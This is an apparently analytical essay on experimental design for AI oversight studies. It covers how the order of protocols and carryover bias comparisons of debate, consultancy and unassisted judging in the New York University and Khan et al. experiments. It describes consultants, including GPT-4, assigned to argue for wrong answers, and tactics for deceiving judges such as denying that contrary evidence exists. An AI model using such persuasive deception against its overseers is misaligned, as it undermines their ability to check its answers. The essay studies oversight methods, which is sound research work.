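The second row shows carryover that depends on the pair of protocols. *Optimal cross-over designs for full interaction models* (2014) states that adding separate effects for the current and previous treatments can be unrealistic and bias the estimates. Similarly, tasters in product tests may judge a sample harshly after one they strongly dislike. An analyst can give each ordered pair its own term, but three protocols have six such pairs and four have 12, so an experiment with few judges would estimate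 each term poorly.

Statisticians usually ignore carryover from treatments before the immediately preceding one. Penn State's *15.3*, a statistics course page, explains that if carryover from the preceding treatment is negligible, carryover from earlier ones usually is too, and that designs to deal with it are cumbersome. This makes sense for a drug that wears off, but a learned strategy is closer to the surgery example in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, where the first treatment cures the patient, so the patient's condition is different when the second begins. A judge who has learned to question consultants still has that skill after a block of unassisted questions.

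Williams also described schedules that balance any number of preceding treatments, as long as their effects add up. For *n* treatments, these need *n*(*n* − 1) sequences when *n* is a prime or a power of a prime, so three protocols need six and four need 12. The six possible orders of three protocols therefore already have this balance, but the analyst still has to specify the right kind of carryover. If a strategy persists, one option is to replace the previous-protocol term with a term for any consultancy that follows a debate, however many periods earlier the debate was. The analyst should choose the carryover model before seeing the results, because trying several and keeping the most favourable would introduce bias. The first-period lead is ten points in every row of the table, so it is a useful check on any of these models.

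None of these schedules shows how judges perform when they keep using the same protocol, which a developer who plans to employ people only as debate judges needs to know. For such a choice, *Optimal cross-over designs for full interaction models* treats the relevant quantity as the effect of a treatment preceded by itself. Researchers can measure this by repeating the last period of each sequence, which gives DCUU, DUCC, CDUU, CUDD, UDCC and UCDD. Each protocol then follows every protocol, including itself, twice. But the repeats all come after judges have used the other two protocols, so they don't show how judges trained only on debate would perform. To measure that, researchers need some judges to spend the first two periods on debate.

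### Long blocks or mixed questions

In the designs described so far, each judge finishes a block of questions under one protocol before starting the next. Researchers can instead mix the protocols question by question, as Khan and colleagues did. A judge might read a debate, then a consultancy, then another debate.

Mixing the protocols spreads practice and fatigue evenly over them within each judge's work. If a judge is tired in the last hour, the fatigue affects both debates and consultancies. Long blocks of one protocol balance these effects only across groups of judges, so if a few judges have an unusually bad afternoon, whichever protocol they had reached can look worse.

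The drawback of mixing is that almost all the answers come from judges who have already used the other protocols. Suppose judges learn a lasting strategy from debate that adds six points in any later consultancy. In a mixed schedule, they learn it early, so nearly all their consultancies benefit and debate's measured lead is close to four points. With long blocks in all six orders, the simple lead across all blocks is seven points, and the first block alone shows the full ten-point lead.

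A mixed experiment cannot recover the ten points afterwards, because only each judge's first answer is free of carryover. With 42 judges, there are 14 such answers per protocol. If two protocols had accuracies of 80% and 70%, the difference would have a standard error of about 16 points.

Mixing also produces many more transitions, and shuffling the questions balances them only on average. Brooks's *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders* shows that one person's sequence can contain every transition equally often, including repeats of the same protocol, only at certain lengths. With three protocols, the length must be one more than a multiple of nine, such as 10, 19 or 28. For example, the ten-question sequence DDCUUCCDUD contains each of the nine possible transitions once. To construct longer sequences, Brooks draws an arrow for each transition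 and finds a route that uses every arrow exactly once. Balancing for the two preceding questions instead of just one requires 27 different triplets, so the sequences soon become long.

Even a perfectly balanced sequence of protocols doesn't balance carryover from the judge's own answers. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measured this carryover in language models. They had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals within one conversation, and repeated this in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best-fitting statistical model used the three previous ratings.

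Li and Ding also simulated choosing the best of six items by average rating. A Williams square improved the choice by one to three percentage points for a judge whose acceptance rate varied markedly with position, and made no detectable difference for a judge whose rate hardly varied. When they fitted a statistical model of the order effects instead of averaging, the Williams square didn't help much for either judge.

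With language models, experimenters can avoid much of this by putting each question in a separate call. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) repeated one set of comparisons in a schedule that balanced position and immediate carryover, and all 816 valid verdicts stayed the same. Human judges remember their earlier work, so researchers have to choose between running each protocol in a block and mixing the protocols together.

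That choice should depend on how a developer would use the judges. If each judge will specialise in one protocol, long blocks are better because the first block measures judges who haven't used the others. If judges will switch between protocols every day, a mixed experiment is closer to the real task. Short blocks are a compromise, and Brooks suggests giving one person the rows of a Latin square as successive blocks. But short blocks leave fewer questions in the first block, so the first-period comparison is noisier.

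### Rotating the questions

Balancing the order of protocols does not control for differences between question sets. If one set of questions is ten points easier than another and every judge answers the easier set under debate, debate will appear ten points better than it is. Researchers therefore need to rotate the sets so that each one appears equally often under each protocol.

Judges remember evidence and plots, so no judge should see the same question or story twice. Different judges therefore have to answer a given question under different protocols. The easiest way to prevent repeats is to use one question per story. If a story has several good questions, researchers can write alternative versions of its question set, as long as each judge sees only one version.

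The rotation also has to fit the order of protocols. If debate usually gets set 1 in the first period and set 2 in the third, a difference in difficulty between the sets will look like practice or fatigue. In *A method for simultaneously counterbalancing condition order and assignment of stimulus materials*, Zeelenberg and Pecher (2014) construct Latin squares that balance the order of conditions and the materials together. An earlier method by Lewis balanced the effect of the immediately preceding condition, and Zeelenberg and Pecher's method also balances the effects of more remote ones.

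### A schedule for 12 judges

Twelve judges are enough to use each of the six orders twice. Four judges start with each protocol, and they can divide equally among four question sets but not among three, so the schedule uses four sets and each judge skips one. In this schedule, D1 means debates on question set 1.

| Judge | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | C2 | U3 |
| 2 | D2 | C1 | U4 |
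| 3 | D3 | U4 | C1 |
| 4 | D4 | U3 | C2 |
| 5 | C1 | D3 | U2 |
| 6 | C2 | D4 | U1 |
| 7 | C3 | U1 | D4 |
| 8 | C4 | U2 | D3 |
| 9 | U1 | D2 | C4 |
| 10 | U2 | D1 | C3 |
| 11 | U3 | C4 | D2 |
| 12 | U4 | C3 | D1 |

In each period, every protocol appears once with every question set. Each of the six transitions between protocols occurs four times, and across those four, the second protocol uses each set once. For example, judges 1, 2, 9 and 10 go from debate to consultancy, and their consultancies use sets 2, 1, 4 and 3.

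If each set has 12 questions from different stories, the experiment needs 48 stories and each judge answers 36 questions. Nine judges answer each question, three under each protocol. The researchers should randomly assign judges to the 12 rows and shuffle the questions within each set separately for each judge.

The schedule allows a first-period comparison in which all three protocols use the same 48 questions. With only four judges per protocol, however, the difference between two protocols has a standard error of about seven points if scores vary as before, so a ten-point lead would not be distinguishable from zero.

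With data from all three periods, the corrected comparison has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point lead. The regression should include a term for each question set because each judge skips one set. It can also estimate the difference in carryover between debate and consultancy, but the 95% interval would extend about nine points either way. An experiment this small could therefore miss a six-point difference, and it has little chance of distinguishing carryover that fades from a strategy that persists.

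Repeating the schedule with three groups of 12 would reduce the standard errors to about 4.1 points for the first period and 1.9 for the corrected comparison. With 36 judges, the first-period data alone would probably be enough to detect a ten-point lead, though not to measure it precisely.

If a judge drops out, the schedule loses its balance. The trial in *Human heat sensation* gave volunteers eight injections in a balanced order and reassigned the sequence of anyone who dropped out to a later volunteer. The same method would keep all 12 rows complete. It would not remove the bias if, for example, less patient judges left after a long block of consultancies, so researchers should also report which judges left and which protocol they were using.

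## The New York University debate study, where conditions were added over time

Balanced schedules only work if every protocol exists when the experiment starts. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates at New York University in February 2023, before they had developed their consultancy protocol. They added consultancy in June, then debates and consultancies with GPT-4 as the experts in July. Any change in the participants between winter and summer could therefore look like a difference between protocols. This is the clearest example of the problem among published oversight experiments, partly because the researchers were open about it.

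### The sessions and their timing

The nineteen participants were all university employees at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They acted as both judges and experts. An even split would have given each person about 22 sessions as a judge and 21 as a debater or consultant, but some worked much faster than others, and people joined and left during the project.

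| Condition | Available from | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | February | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | June | 96 | 74% |
| AI debate | July | 87 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | July | 76 | 80% |

Data collection ended in August. Human debate and human consultancy differed significantly (*p* = 0.04). The two AI conditions did not differ significantly from each other or from the human ones.

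Michael and colleagues say they were trying to collect as much data as possible within the limits of engineering capacity, annotators' availability and their own foresight. The result resembles a two-period experiment in which everyone starts with debate. There were probably some exceptions, since people who joined in the summer may have started debate and consultancy at about the same time, and the research team had tried all four conditions on themselves in pilots. But no group of judges started with consultancy and moved to debate later, so nothing balances the effect of order.

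### Why judges received feedback

Judges saw the correct answer after every session, and a leaderboard ranked them by average score. Michael and colleagues wanted to get as close as possible to the Nash equilibrium of debate between humans, a set of strategies from which no participant could gain by changing only their own. People need practice to get close, and the study had only a few hundred sessions, so the researchers used feedback to speed up learning. They note that a deployed debate system might not have such feedback.

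Giving feedback is a sensible way to study skilled judges, but it makes the dates of the sessions matter more. If the feedback worked, a debate in August is a better measure of what the researchers wanted to know than one in February, when everyone was still learning. The 84% figure averages over both early and late debates. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback in their later study, so they had less reason to expect improvement over time.

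When regular group feedback sessions began, participants were already experienced with human debates but still getting used to consultancy and AI experts, so they mostly discussed those two. Judges therefore had more practice at debate when they started consultancy, but they received more coaching on consultancy.

### What the robustness checks control for

The test that gave *p* = 0.04 treats the sessions as independent draws from the same population. In an appendix, Michael and colleagues explain that this isn't strictly true, because they drew several questions from each story, ran more than one session on some questions, and had a changing set of participants. They then report two checks.

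The researchers checked whether the choice of story or question largely determined the outcome. If some stories were easy and others very hard, judgments on the same story would tend to be all correct or all wrong, and would vary less than judgments in general. The researchers scored each judgment as 1 or 0 and compared the variances within each condition. For human debates, the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories and within questions. Grouping reduced the variance only for human consultancy, from 0.20 overall to 0.19 within stories.

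This is some reassurance that repeated stories did not make the sample much less informative than it looks. However, the check compares sessions within one condition at a time, so it can't show whether the consultancies had harder questions than the debates. It would also miss modest differences. If judges got 79% of debates right on half of the stories and 89% on the other half, the variance would be 0.134 overall and would average 0.132 within each half, and both figures round to 0.13. A rise from 79% in spring to 89% in summer would be just as hard to detect.

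The other check deals with differences in skill between judges, which were large. The two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, while the others got about 80% of theirs right. If those two had judged many debates and few consultancies, they alone could have produced several points of debate's lead.

To allow for this, Michael and colleagues fitted a model of each judge's chance of being right:

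log-odds of a correct judgment = baseline + condition + judge's general skill + judge's skill in that condition

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Human debate was the baseline, with a log-odds of 1.8. This means odds of about six to one, or 86% accuracy for a typical judge. The term for human consultancy was −0.7, which halves the odds to about three to one, or 75% accuracy. The difference remained barely significant (*p* = 0.0487).

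So the lead probably isn't explained by stronger judges having done more of the debates. But the model has no term for the date, and it assumes each judge's general skill stayed constant from February to August. If a judge improved over the spring and then started on consultancies, the improvement would appear as an effect of consultancy. The model also has no term for the debater or consultant. If the people who argued in the summer were unusually persuasive liars, their skill would appear as an effect of the protocol.

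### How the timing could have understated debate's advantage

The most obvious way the order could have helped consultancy is through general practice at judging. A judge who had been there since February had months of practice before the first consultancy. That practice could have helped in all of the consultancies but not in the early debates. Judges may also have learned from debates to look for what a consultant leaves out.

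Experience of debate could also make dishonest consultants easier to catch. One consultancy was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling" in the story "Muck Man", and the dishonest consultant argued for superhuman powers. In the opening speech, the consultant mentioned that the main character also wanted a shorter prison sentence, "which I'm sure debater B will cite". The judge replied that there was no debater B, then asked what such a debater would argue.

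The shorter sentence was part of the correct answer, which the judge eventually chose. Dealing with a point before your opponent raises it makes sense in a debate, but in a consultancy it tells the judge about a point that nobody else would have raised. This is only one transcript, and Michael and colleagues chose it as an unusual success for consultancy, but it is a fairly direct sign of someone carrying a habit from one protocol into the other.

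### How the timing could have overstated it

Some habits that work in debate are harmful in consultancy. If a debater's opponent doesn't challenge a claim, the claim is probably true, but a consultant has no opponent, so the lack of a challenge isn't evidence for the claim. Judges who had spent four months on debates might have kept trusting unchallenged claims after moving to consultancy. The group advised judges not to believe a consultant just because the consultant engaged with their questions, which suggests that some judges had been too trusting.

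Judges also had more practice with debate. An even split would give each participant about eight human debates and five human consultancies. The consultancy average therefore comes from people who were newer to the protocol than those behind the debate average, which could make consultancy look worse even if practice helps equally with both.

The experts had also practised. By June, those who had been debating since February had often argued for wrong answers, because the researchers assigned sides at random. In a debate, a more skilled liar faces an honest opponent who has also improved, whereas a consultancy has no opponent to help the judge. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, and the feedback sessions may have made them better at it. Suggestions in those sessions included saying that the text contained no evidence for the other answer and appearing to comply with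 the judge's requests.

Whether practised consultants bias the results depends on the research question. Someone worried about very capable AI systems would want to test judges against skilled liars, but a fair comparison would then need equally practised debaters, which the early debates did not have.

Fatigue seems less likely to matter. About 43 sessions in seven months, counting both roles, is a light load, although people may have lost interest over time. Changes in who took part are harder to rule out. The model of judges' skill partly accounts for their effect on judging, but if the summer participants were better at arguing for wrong answers, consultancy accuracy would have fallen for a reason unrelated to the date or the protocol.

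Of these effects, practice probably matters most, since the researchers were deliberately trying to produce it. It doesn't clearly favour either protocol, because general skill would help with the later consultancies and long experience of debate would help most with the later debates.

### How much a few points would matter

The percentages correspond to about 130 correct judgments out of 154 for human debate and 71 out of 96 for human consultancy. Assuming the sessions are independent, the 95% interval for debate's lead over consultancy runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. If judges had got one more debate wrong, the *p*-value would have been 0.06. A very small order effect could therefore have determined whether the result was statistically significant.

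To see how a change over time would affect the size of the lead, suppose that 100 of the 154 human debates took place before the first consultancy. (Michael and colleagues do not report the actual number.) The fairest comparison would be between the consultancies and the other 54 debates. The table shows how accurate judges would have to be in those later debates for the overall accuracy to be 84%.

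| Change in debate accuracy after consultancies began | Accuracy in later debates | Lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10 points | 90% | 16 points |
| Up 5 points | 87% | 13 points |
| None | 84% | 10 points |
| Down 5 points | 81% | 7 points |
| Down 10 points | 78% | 4 points |

The lead would have disappeared only if debate accuracy had fallen by about 15 points, which seems unlikely for judges who got feedback after every session.

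This calculation only covers changes that show up in debates. Carryover from debate to consultancy would be an additional effect, and here it would change debate's lead by its full size, whereas averaging over both orders would halve that change. If experience of debate raised consultancy accuracy by six points, judges new to both protocols would have scored 68% in consultancies and debate's lead would be 16 points. If debate habits instead lowered it by six points, these judges would have scored 80% and the lead would be four points.

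Khan and colleagues also found that debate beat consultancy with human judges, as Michael (2024) pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research. He cautioned that his own result came from only one domain. The timing of the conditions is a separate caveat, and it applies mainly to the size of the advantage. With moderate order effects, the published figures would be compatible with a true lead of four points or of 16.

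### The AI conditions came last

Michael and colleagues also conclude that as experts become more skilled, judges become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. With GPT-4, a much weaker debater than the students, judge accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. With human experts, it was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy. If that pattern is real, debate should become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing.

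The AI sessions started in July, so timing could also affect this comparison. If practice had made judges six points more accurate by the time they worked with GPT-4, the AI conditions would have scored 72% and 74% without it. Consultancy accuracy would then be the same with human and AI experts, while the improvement in debate would double to 12 points. If judges had instead become six points less accurate, the improvement in debate would vanish and the fall in consultancy would double. A uniform change over time can't produce both the improvement in debate and the fall in consultancy, but it could easily produce one of them.

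Judges also had to learn to handle GPT-4. In the feedback sessions, they advised each other to ask it to summarize the whole story or to ask about the other answer, because its replies often made it clear when it was arguing for something false. Judges were right in 87% of consultancies where the AI was dishonest, compared with 74% where it was honest. Tactics like these may have raised accuracy in the later AI sessions without making judges better at assessing human consultants.

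Judges also differed much more in AI consultancy than in the other conditions. According to the fitted model, a judge one standard deviation above average would get about 97% right, and a judge one standard deviation below would get about 52%. In human consultancy, the figures are 86% and 60%. Perhaps some judges had learned how to expose GPT-4 and others had not. The estimate is rough, however, because there were only 76 sessions.

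Experience could also have lowered accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with a probability of 50% would score −1. The average scores were lower than this, at −1.20 in AI debates and −1.16 in AI consultancies, so judges would have scored better on average by stopping at once. In the feedback sessions, participants suggested ending unhelpful AI sessions early with low confidence. This would improve a judge's score, but it could also lower accuracy by leading to more guesses.

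The comparison between AI debate and AI consultancy is less vulnerable to timing effects, because both became available in July. Consultancy was two points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from a 15-point lead for consultancy to a ten-point lead for debate, so the result is compatible with the same advantage for debate that the researchers found with human experts. On the published figures, debate's advantage was 12 points larger with human experts than with AI, with an interval from about −4 to 29. Even without any order effects, the data would be weak evidence that debate's advantage grows with the skill of the experts.

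### What the released data could settle

Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) published the study's data in the university's archive as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*. Other researchers could use the date, judge and experts for each session to check some of these possibilities.

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem in platform trials, which add new treatments while the trial is running and compare them all with one control group. Patients who joined the control group before a treatment was available are called non-concurrent controls, and the human debates from before June are the equivalent here. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022) explain in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* that including such controls without adjustment can bias the comparison if outcomes change over time. Researchers can either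 leave them out or keep them and add a term for the period to the statistical model.

The simplest reanalysis would be to leave out the early debates. This would remove the effect of any general improvement between the spring and the summer, but it would make the estimate of debate's lead less precise. With 54 later debates, as in the example above, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either way, so a ten-point lead would no longer be significant. If very few human debates took place after June, there would be almost nothing to compare.

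A period term wouldn't help much with this, because human debate was the only condition at New York University before June. In the trials that Bofill Roig and colleagues consider, another treatment runs alongside the control group from the beginning, and its results help to show how outcomes changed over time. In one of their examples, using the early controls in this way reduces the variance of the estimated control result by 25%. The early debates at New York University could still help to estimate each judge's skill, but otherwise the comparison would depend on the later debates.

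The method also assumes that outcomes change by the same amount in every group, on the model's scale. Bofill Roig and colleagues find that when this is false, the estimates can be biased and false positives can be more common. The assumption is doubtful here because judges who already knew debate well were still learning how to handle consultants.

Comparing sessions from the same month would be better than treating the whole summer as one period. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* notes that changes over time can also cause bias when the share of patients assigned to each treatment varies. If most of the summer's debates took place in June and most of its consultancies in August, the judges would have had two more months of practice by the time of the consultancies.

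Researchers could also look for practice effects by checking whether judges were more accurate in their later debates than in their earlier ones. A plot for each judge would show any dramatic change. But with 77 debates in each half, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it were about 16 percentage points or more. It would probably miss a five-point improvement, which would still be large enough to matter.

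A fuller model could include the number of debates and consultancies each judge had already done, along with terms for the experts. Judges who joined in the summer would be especially useful, because some may have tried consultancy with little experience of debate. If they did worse than longer-serving judges, that would suggest that practice with debate helps. However, judges did not join early or late at random. The summer recruits might have been better or worse judges anyway, and they could have learned tactics from colleagues before their first session.

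## The Khan et al. debate study, where protocols were mixed within each judge's questions

Judges at New York University had practised debate for months before they first tried consultancy. Khan and colleagues instead gave every judge both protocols in the same weeks and shuffled the questions, so changes over time were unlikely to favour either one. But their result is for judges who had already practised both, and their figure for unassisted judgment comes from a separate experiment near the end.

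The experts in the main test were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of late 2023. The accuracy figures reflect how people judged the models of that time and could differ for current models.

### From training to the test

Debate and consultancy each had a static version, in which judges read a complete three-round transcript, and an interactive version, in which they could comment or ask questions between rounds.

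The 30 recruits started with 24 easy training questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, six under each protocol, and saw the correct answer after each one. All the later questions were hard questions about science fiction stories, and judges never saw the correct answers. Khan and colleagues wanted a method that people could learn on easy questions with known answers and then use on hard questions without an answer key.

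The researchers then selected judges using the recruits' answers to 24 hard questions, again six per protocol. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. They avoided selecting on accuracy because that would have required the correct answers. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

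The 21 remaining judges spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments while the researchers adjusted the models, prompts and word limits. The eighth experiment was the main test, and two more followed. In most of the experiments, the experts wrote several drafts of each argument and another language model picked the most persuasive one.

| Experiment | Start | Questions | Judgments | Format and main changes |
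|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 November | 32 | 567 | Static and interactive; an earlier GPT-4 model, one draft |
| 2 | 15 November | 16 | 152 | Static; GPT-4-Turbo, best of four drafts |
| 3 | 16 November | 16 | 170 | Static; prompt encouraging more conflict between debaters |
| 4 | 24 November | 16 | 336 | Static debates only; experts revise after criticism |
| 5 | 30 November | 32 | 578 | Static; short arguments against long ones |
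| 6 | 7 December | 16 | 318 | Static; equal word limits for debate and consultancy |
| 7 | 12 December | 16 | 241 | Interactive; new consultant prompt |
| 8 (main test) | 20 December | 47 | 953 | Static and interactive; best of 16 drafts |
| 9 | 10 January | 24 | 480 | Unassisted judgment |
| 10 | 12 January | 32 | 519 | Weaker models as experts |

The seven practice experiments produced 2,362 judgments, or about 112 per judge. With training and selection included, the average judge had answered about 160 questions before the main test began.

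### How the test assigned protocols to questions

In the main test, Khan and colleagues used a Latin square to vary which questions went with which protocol. The table illustrates this with four judges and four questions.

| Judge | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy |
| 2 | Static consultancy | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate |
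| 3 | Interactive debate | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy |
| 4 | Interactive consultancy | Static debate | Static consultancy | Interactive debate |

The square's columns are questions, not positions in time, so it controls for question difficulty but not order. Under each protocol, each judge answered about 12 questions and each question received about five judgments. A hard question therefore lowered all four protocols' averages by about the same amount.

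The researchers shuffled the 47 questions separately for each judge to deal with order. This came close to balancing the order of the protocols, though shuffling doesn't guarantee balance. One judge's debates might come a few places later on average than their consultancies, but these differences mostly cancel over 21 judges. If judges became ten percentage points more accurate between the first question and the last, the typical error in debate's lead would be about 0.2 points. Debates and consultancies each followed a debate about half the time, so a short-lived effect on the next question would cancel too.

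Judges given the same question and protocol still read different transcripts, because the experts argued the question again for each judge. One badly argued debate could therefore mislead only one judge.

Judges received no feedback after training, but they could still learn from the transcripts. When one debater quotes a passage that refutes the other's claim, the judge sees what a misleading argument looks like.

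### Debate's lead over consultancy

Debate's ten-point lead (88% against 78%) was significant for both the static protocols (*p* = 0.001) and the interactive ones (*p* = 0.048).

Static and interactive debate had identical accuracy, so the weaker result for interactive debate suggests that live questions helped judges somewhat in consultancy. If all the judgments were independent, these *p*-values would correspond to a lead over consultancy of 11 or 12 points for static debate and six or seven for interactive debate. Carryover could produce this pattern, because a practised judge can use tactics against a consultant only when the consultant will answer. But live questions might help new judges just as much, and the pattern could also be chance, since the two leads differ by only about one standard error.

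The interactive result is also close to the 0.05 threshold for significance, while the static result is much further from it. Each judge gave many answers and about 20 judges answered each question, so a different way of accounting for this grouping could move the interactive result's *p*-value across the threshold.

Language models also served as judges, and they retained nothing from earlier questions. The best model scored 76% in debates and 54% in consultancies, a gap that order effects among people can't explain. This result doesn't show how much order affected the human judges, but it makes it less likely that debate's advantage came from the order in which they saw the protocols.

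The size of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy depends on the experts, so it may differ with other models. With language models as judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In the later study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical views. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines whether debate gives weak judges a better signal for training.

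### Expectations about the next consultant

Carryover can also occur between questions under the same protocol if a judge's experience with one consultant affects how they treat the next. Khan and colleagues assigned each consultant's side at random so that judges could not predict it from earlier consultants. But this could give a judge an uneven mix of honest and dishonest consultants, which could distort the judge's score because judges did much better with honest ones.

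Suppose a judge is right about 95% of honest consultants and 60% of dishonest ones. The judge would get 86% right overall with nine honest consultants and three dishonest ones, but only 69% with three honest and nine dishonest. The researchers therefore calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two, which gives 77.5% in both cases.

This corrects for the uneven mix, but judges may still expect a change after a run of similar cases. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to avoid making the same decision twice in a row, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, in which people underestimate how often streaks occur by chance. A judge who has just believed four consultants might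 expect the next one to lie, even if the experimenters chose each side by a coin flip.

The working-paper version, *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, reports that the tendency was stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and when decision-makers had less experience or weaker incentives to be accurate. By these criteria, the oversight judges had some protection, because they were experienced and the debates mixed in with the consultancies broke up the streaks. But the cases were very similar, and Khan and colleagues paid the judges by the hour.

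Contrast between cases could have a similar effect. For example, an evasive consultant might seem more suspicious after a forthcoming one. The working paper doesn't completely rule out contrast as an explanation for its own results.

If judges did expect alternation, it probably lowered their accuracy in consultancy, because the next consultant was equally likely to be honest whatever they expected. Judges could make the same mistake in debates by leaning towards answer B after choosing A several times. In consultancy, they could also expect honest and dishonest consultants to alternate. If these expectations lowered accuracy by two points more in consultancy than in debate, debate's lead would be eight points for judgments made in isolation.

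The data from the main test could reveal only a strong tendency for judges' decisions about one consultant to affect their decisions about the next. If judges agreed with 60% of consultants, comparing their agreement rates after agreeing with the previous consultant and after rejecting one would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points. A smaller tendency could still lower accuracy by a point or two.

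The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, which also limits where the results apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes debate's advantage as holding under this condition. People who use an assistant that is usually right would form different expectations about its next answer.

### A lead among practised judges

Shuffling the protocols cannot remove the effect of a lasting skill that judges learn in one protocol and use in the other. Debate's ten-point lead would be 16 points among newcomers if experience of debate had made the judges six points better at consultancy, and four points if it had made them six points worse. The ten-point lead therefore applies to people who regularly use both protocols, and it could be several points off for a developer who plans to train people only as consultancy judges.

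Judges probably had slightly more practice with debate, because the fourth experiment had no consultancies. If the other practice experiments split their judgments evenly between debate and consultancy, the average judge had seen about 88 debates and 72 consultancies before the main test. After 72 consultancies, another 16 would probably have made little difference.

The earlier experiments tracked the same judges over several weeks, and accuracy in static debate ranged from 86% to 92% across them. These results are not a learning curve, because the researchers changed the models, prompts, drafting methods and word limits along the way and used new questions in each experiment.

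Chance alone could explain the range. The smallest experiment had about 76 debates, so its accuracy has a standard error of more than three percentage points. If true accuracy had been 89% in all seven experiments, samples of these sizes would typically produce a range of six or seven points.

Judges' improvement in consultancy would be even harder to see because the consultants were changing too. By the main test, they were choosing the best of 16 drafts, and this kind of selection made consultants more misleading to language-model judges. Human judges could have become better at questioning consultants without scoring any higher.

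Debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both, starting with the first, when judges had answered 48 questions, so its lead didn't appear only after long practice. But even in the first experiment, judges had already used both protocols in training, so the study didn't test how newcomers would do.

An earlier study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), did measure the effect of practice. In it, 194 online workers answered questions about long passages, with 90 seconds to look at each one. Workers saw the passage alone, the passage with selected quotations, or the passage with quotations and an argument for each answer. They worked under one condition at a time and moved between conditions in a random, counterbalanced order over three rounds. After every answer, they learned whether it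 was right.

Among workers who completed at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten tasks and the last ten. The increase was similar in all three conditions, so counterbalancing would remove most of its effect from the comparison. Parrish and colleagues suggest that workers either became familiar with the format or found a moderately effective strategy.

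The study's survey suggests that practice also changed how some workers used the arguments. Of 91 respondents, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them halfway through after finding them too misleading. A worker who had stopped trusting arguments would probably also distrust them in any later protocol. But mistrust didn't predict accuracy, and the researchers did not compare workers who saw the conditions in different orders.

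Parrish and colleagues' results also help estimate how much precision researchers gain by reusing judges. The correlation between workers' accuracy in different conditions ranged from 0.15 to 0.43, below the 0.5 assumed in the earlier 40-judge example. At a correlation of 0.3, and without carryover, a pooled comparison would need 35% as many participants as a between-judge experiment, compared with 25% in that example.

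A follow-up study shows how an experiment that reuses judges can still have a fixed order. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 16 judges answered with and without arguments and saw their bonus after each question. Partway through, the researchers changed the bonuses so that judges should abstain if they were less than 75% sure, rather than less than 60%. In the first judgments without arguments, abstentions rose from 8% to 23%.

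Such a large increase probably came from the new bonuses and their accompanying instructions. Arguments had seemed slightly harmful under the old bonuses but not under the new ones. Parrish and colleagues suggest that arguments may do more harm when the stakes are low. The difference was not significant, and because every judge had the old bonuses first, judges might also have become better at handling misleading arguments.

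### The unassisted baseline came last

The 60% accuracy for unassisted judgment comes from experiment 9, which began three weeks into the four-week main test. Judges worked through the experiments in sequence, so each reached this unassisted baseline only after finishing the main test. By then, the average judge had answered about 205 questions, all with help.

Practice could have raised the 60% that judges scored without assistance. They had seen many pairs of answers and may have learned what a correct one tends to sound like. If newcomers would have scored 55%, the published results understate how much debate adds to a newcomer's unassisted judgment.

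Most of this practice doesn't affect the comparison with the 88% in debates, because it also came before the main test. The only extra practice was the roughly 45 questions that the average judge answered in the main test. The online workers gained about four points over at least 50 tasks with feedback on every answer, so a gain of one or two points from 45 questions without feedback seems more plausible.

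Lower effort could have reduced the baseline figure. After two months of reading evidence, judges had to choose between two answers without any. In a survey during the practice phase, 81% of the judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. The interface also didn't let judges enter 50%, so even those with no idea had to favour one answer. Judges favoured one answer position more strongly in the baseline than when they had transcripts, as we would expect if some were guessing.

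However, guessing cannot lower the average very far, because a guess is still right half of the time. If a fifth of the answers were careless guesses, judges would have scored 62.5% on the rest. For their true accuracy to be 70%, half of the answers would have to be careless guesses. A few points in either direction therefore seems a reasonable allowance for order effects. That is far too little to erase debate's 28-point lead over unassisted judgment, and probably too little to erase consultancy's 18-point lead.

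The choice of questions may matter more than the order. If unassisted accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, average accuracy over 24 questions would have a standard error of about four points, however many judges answered them.

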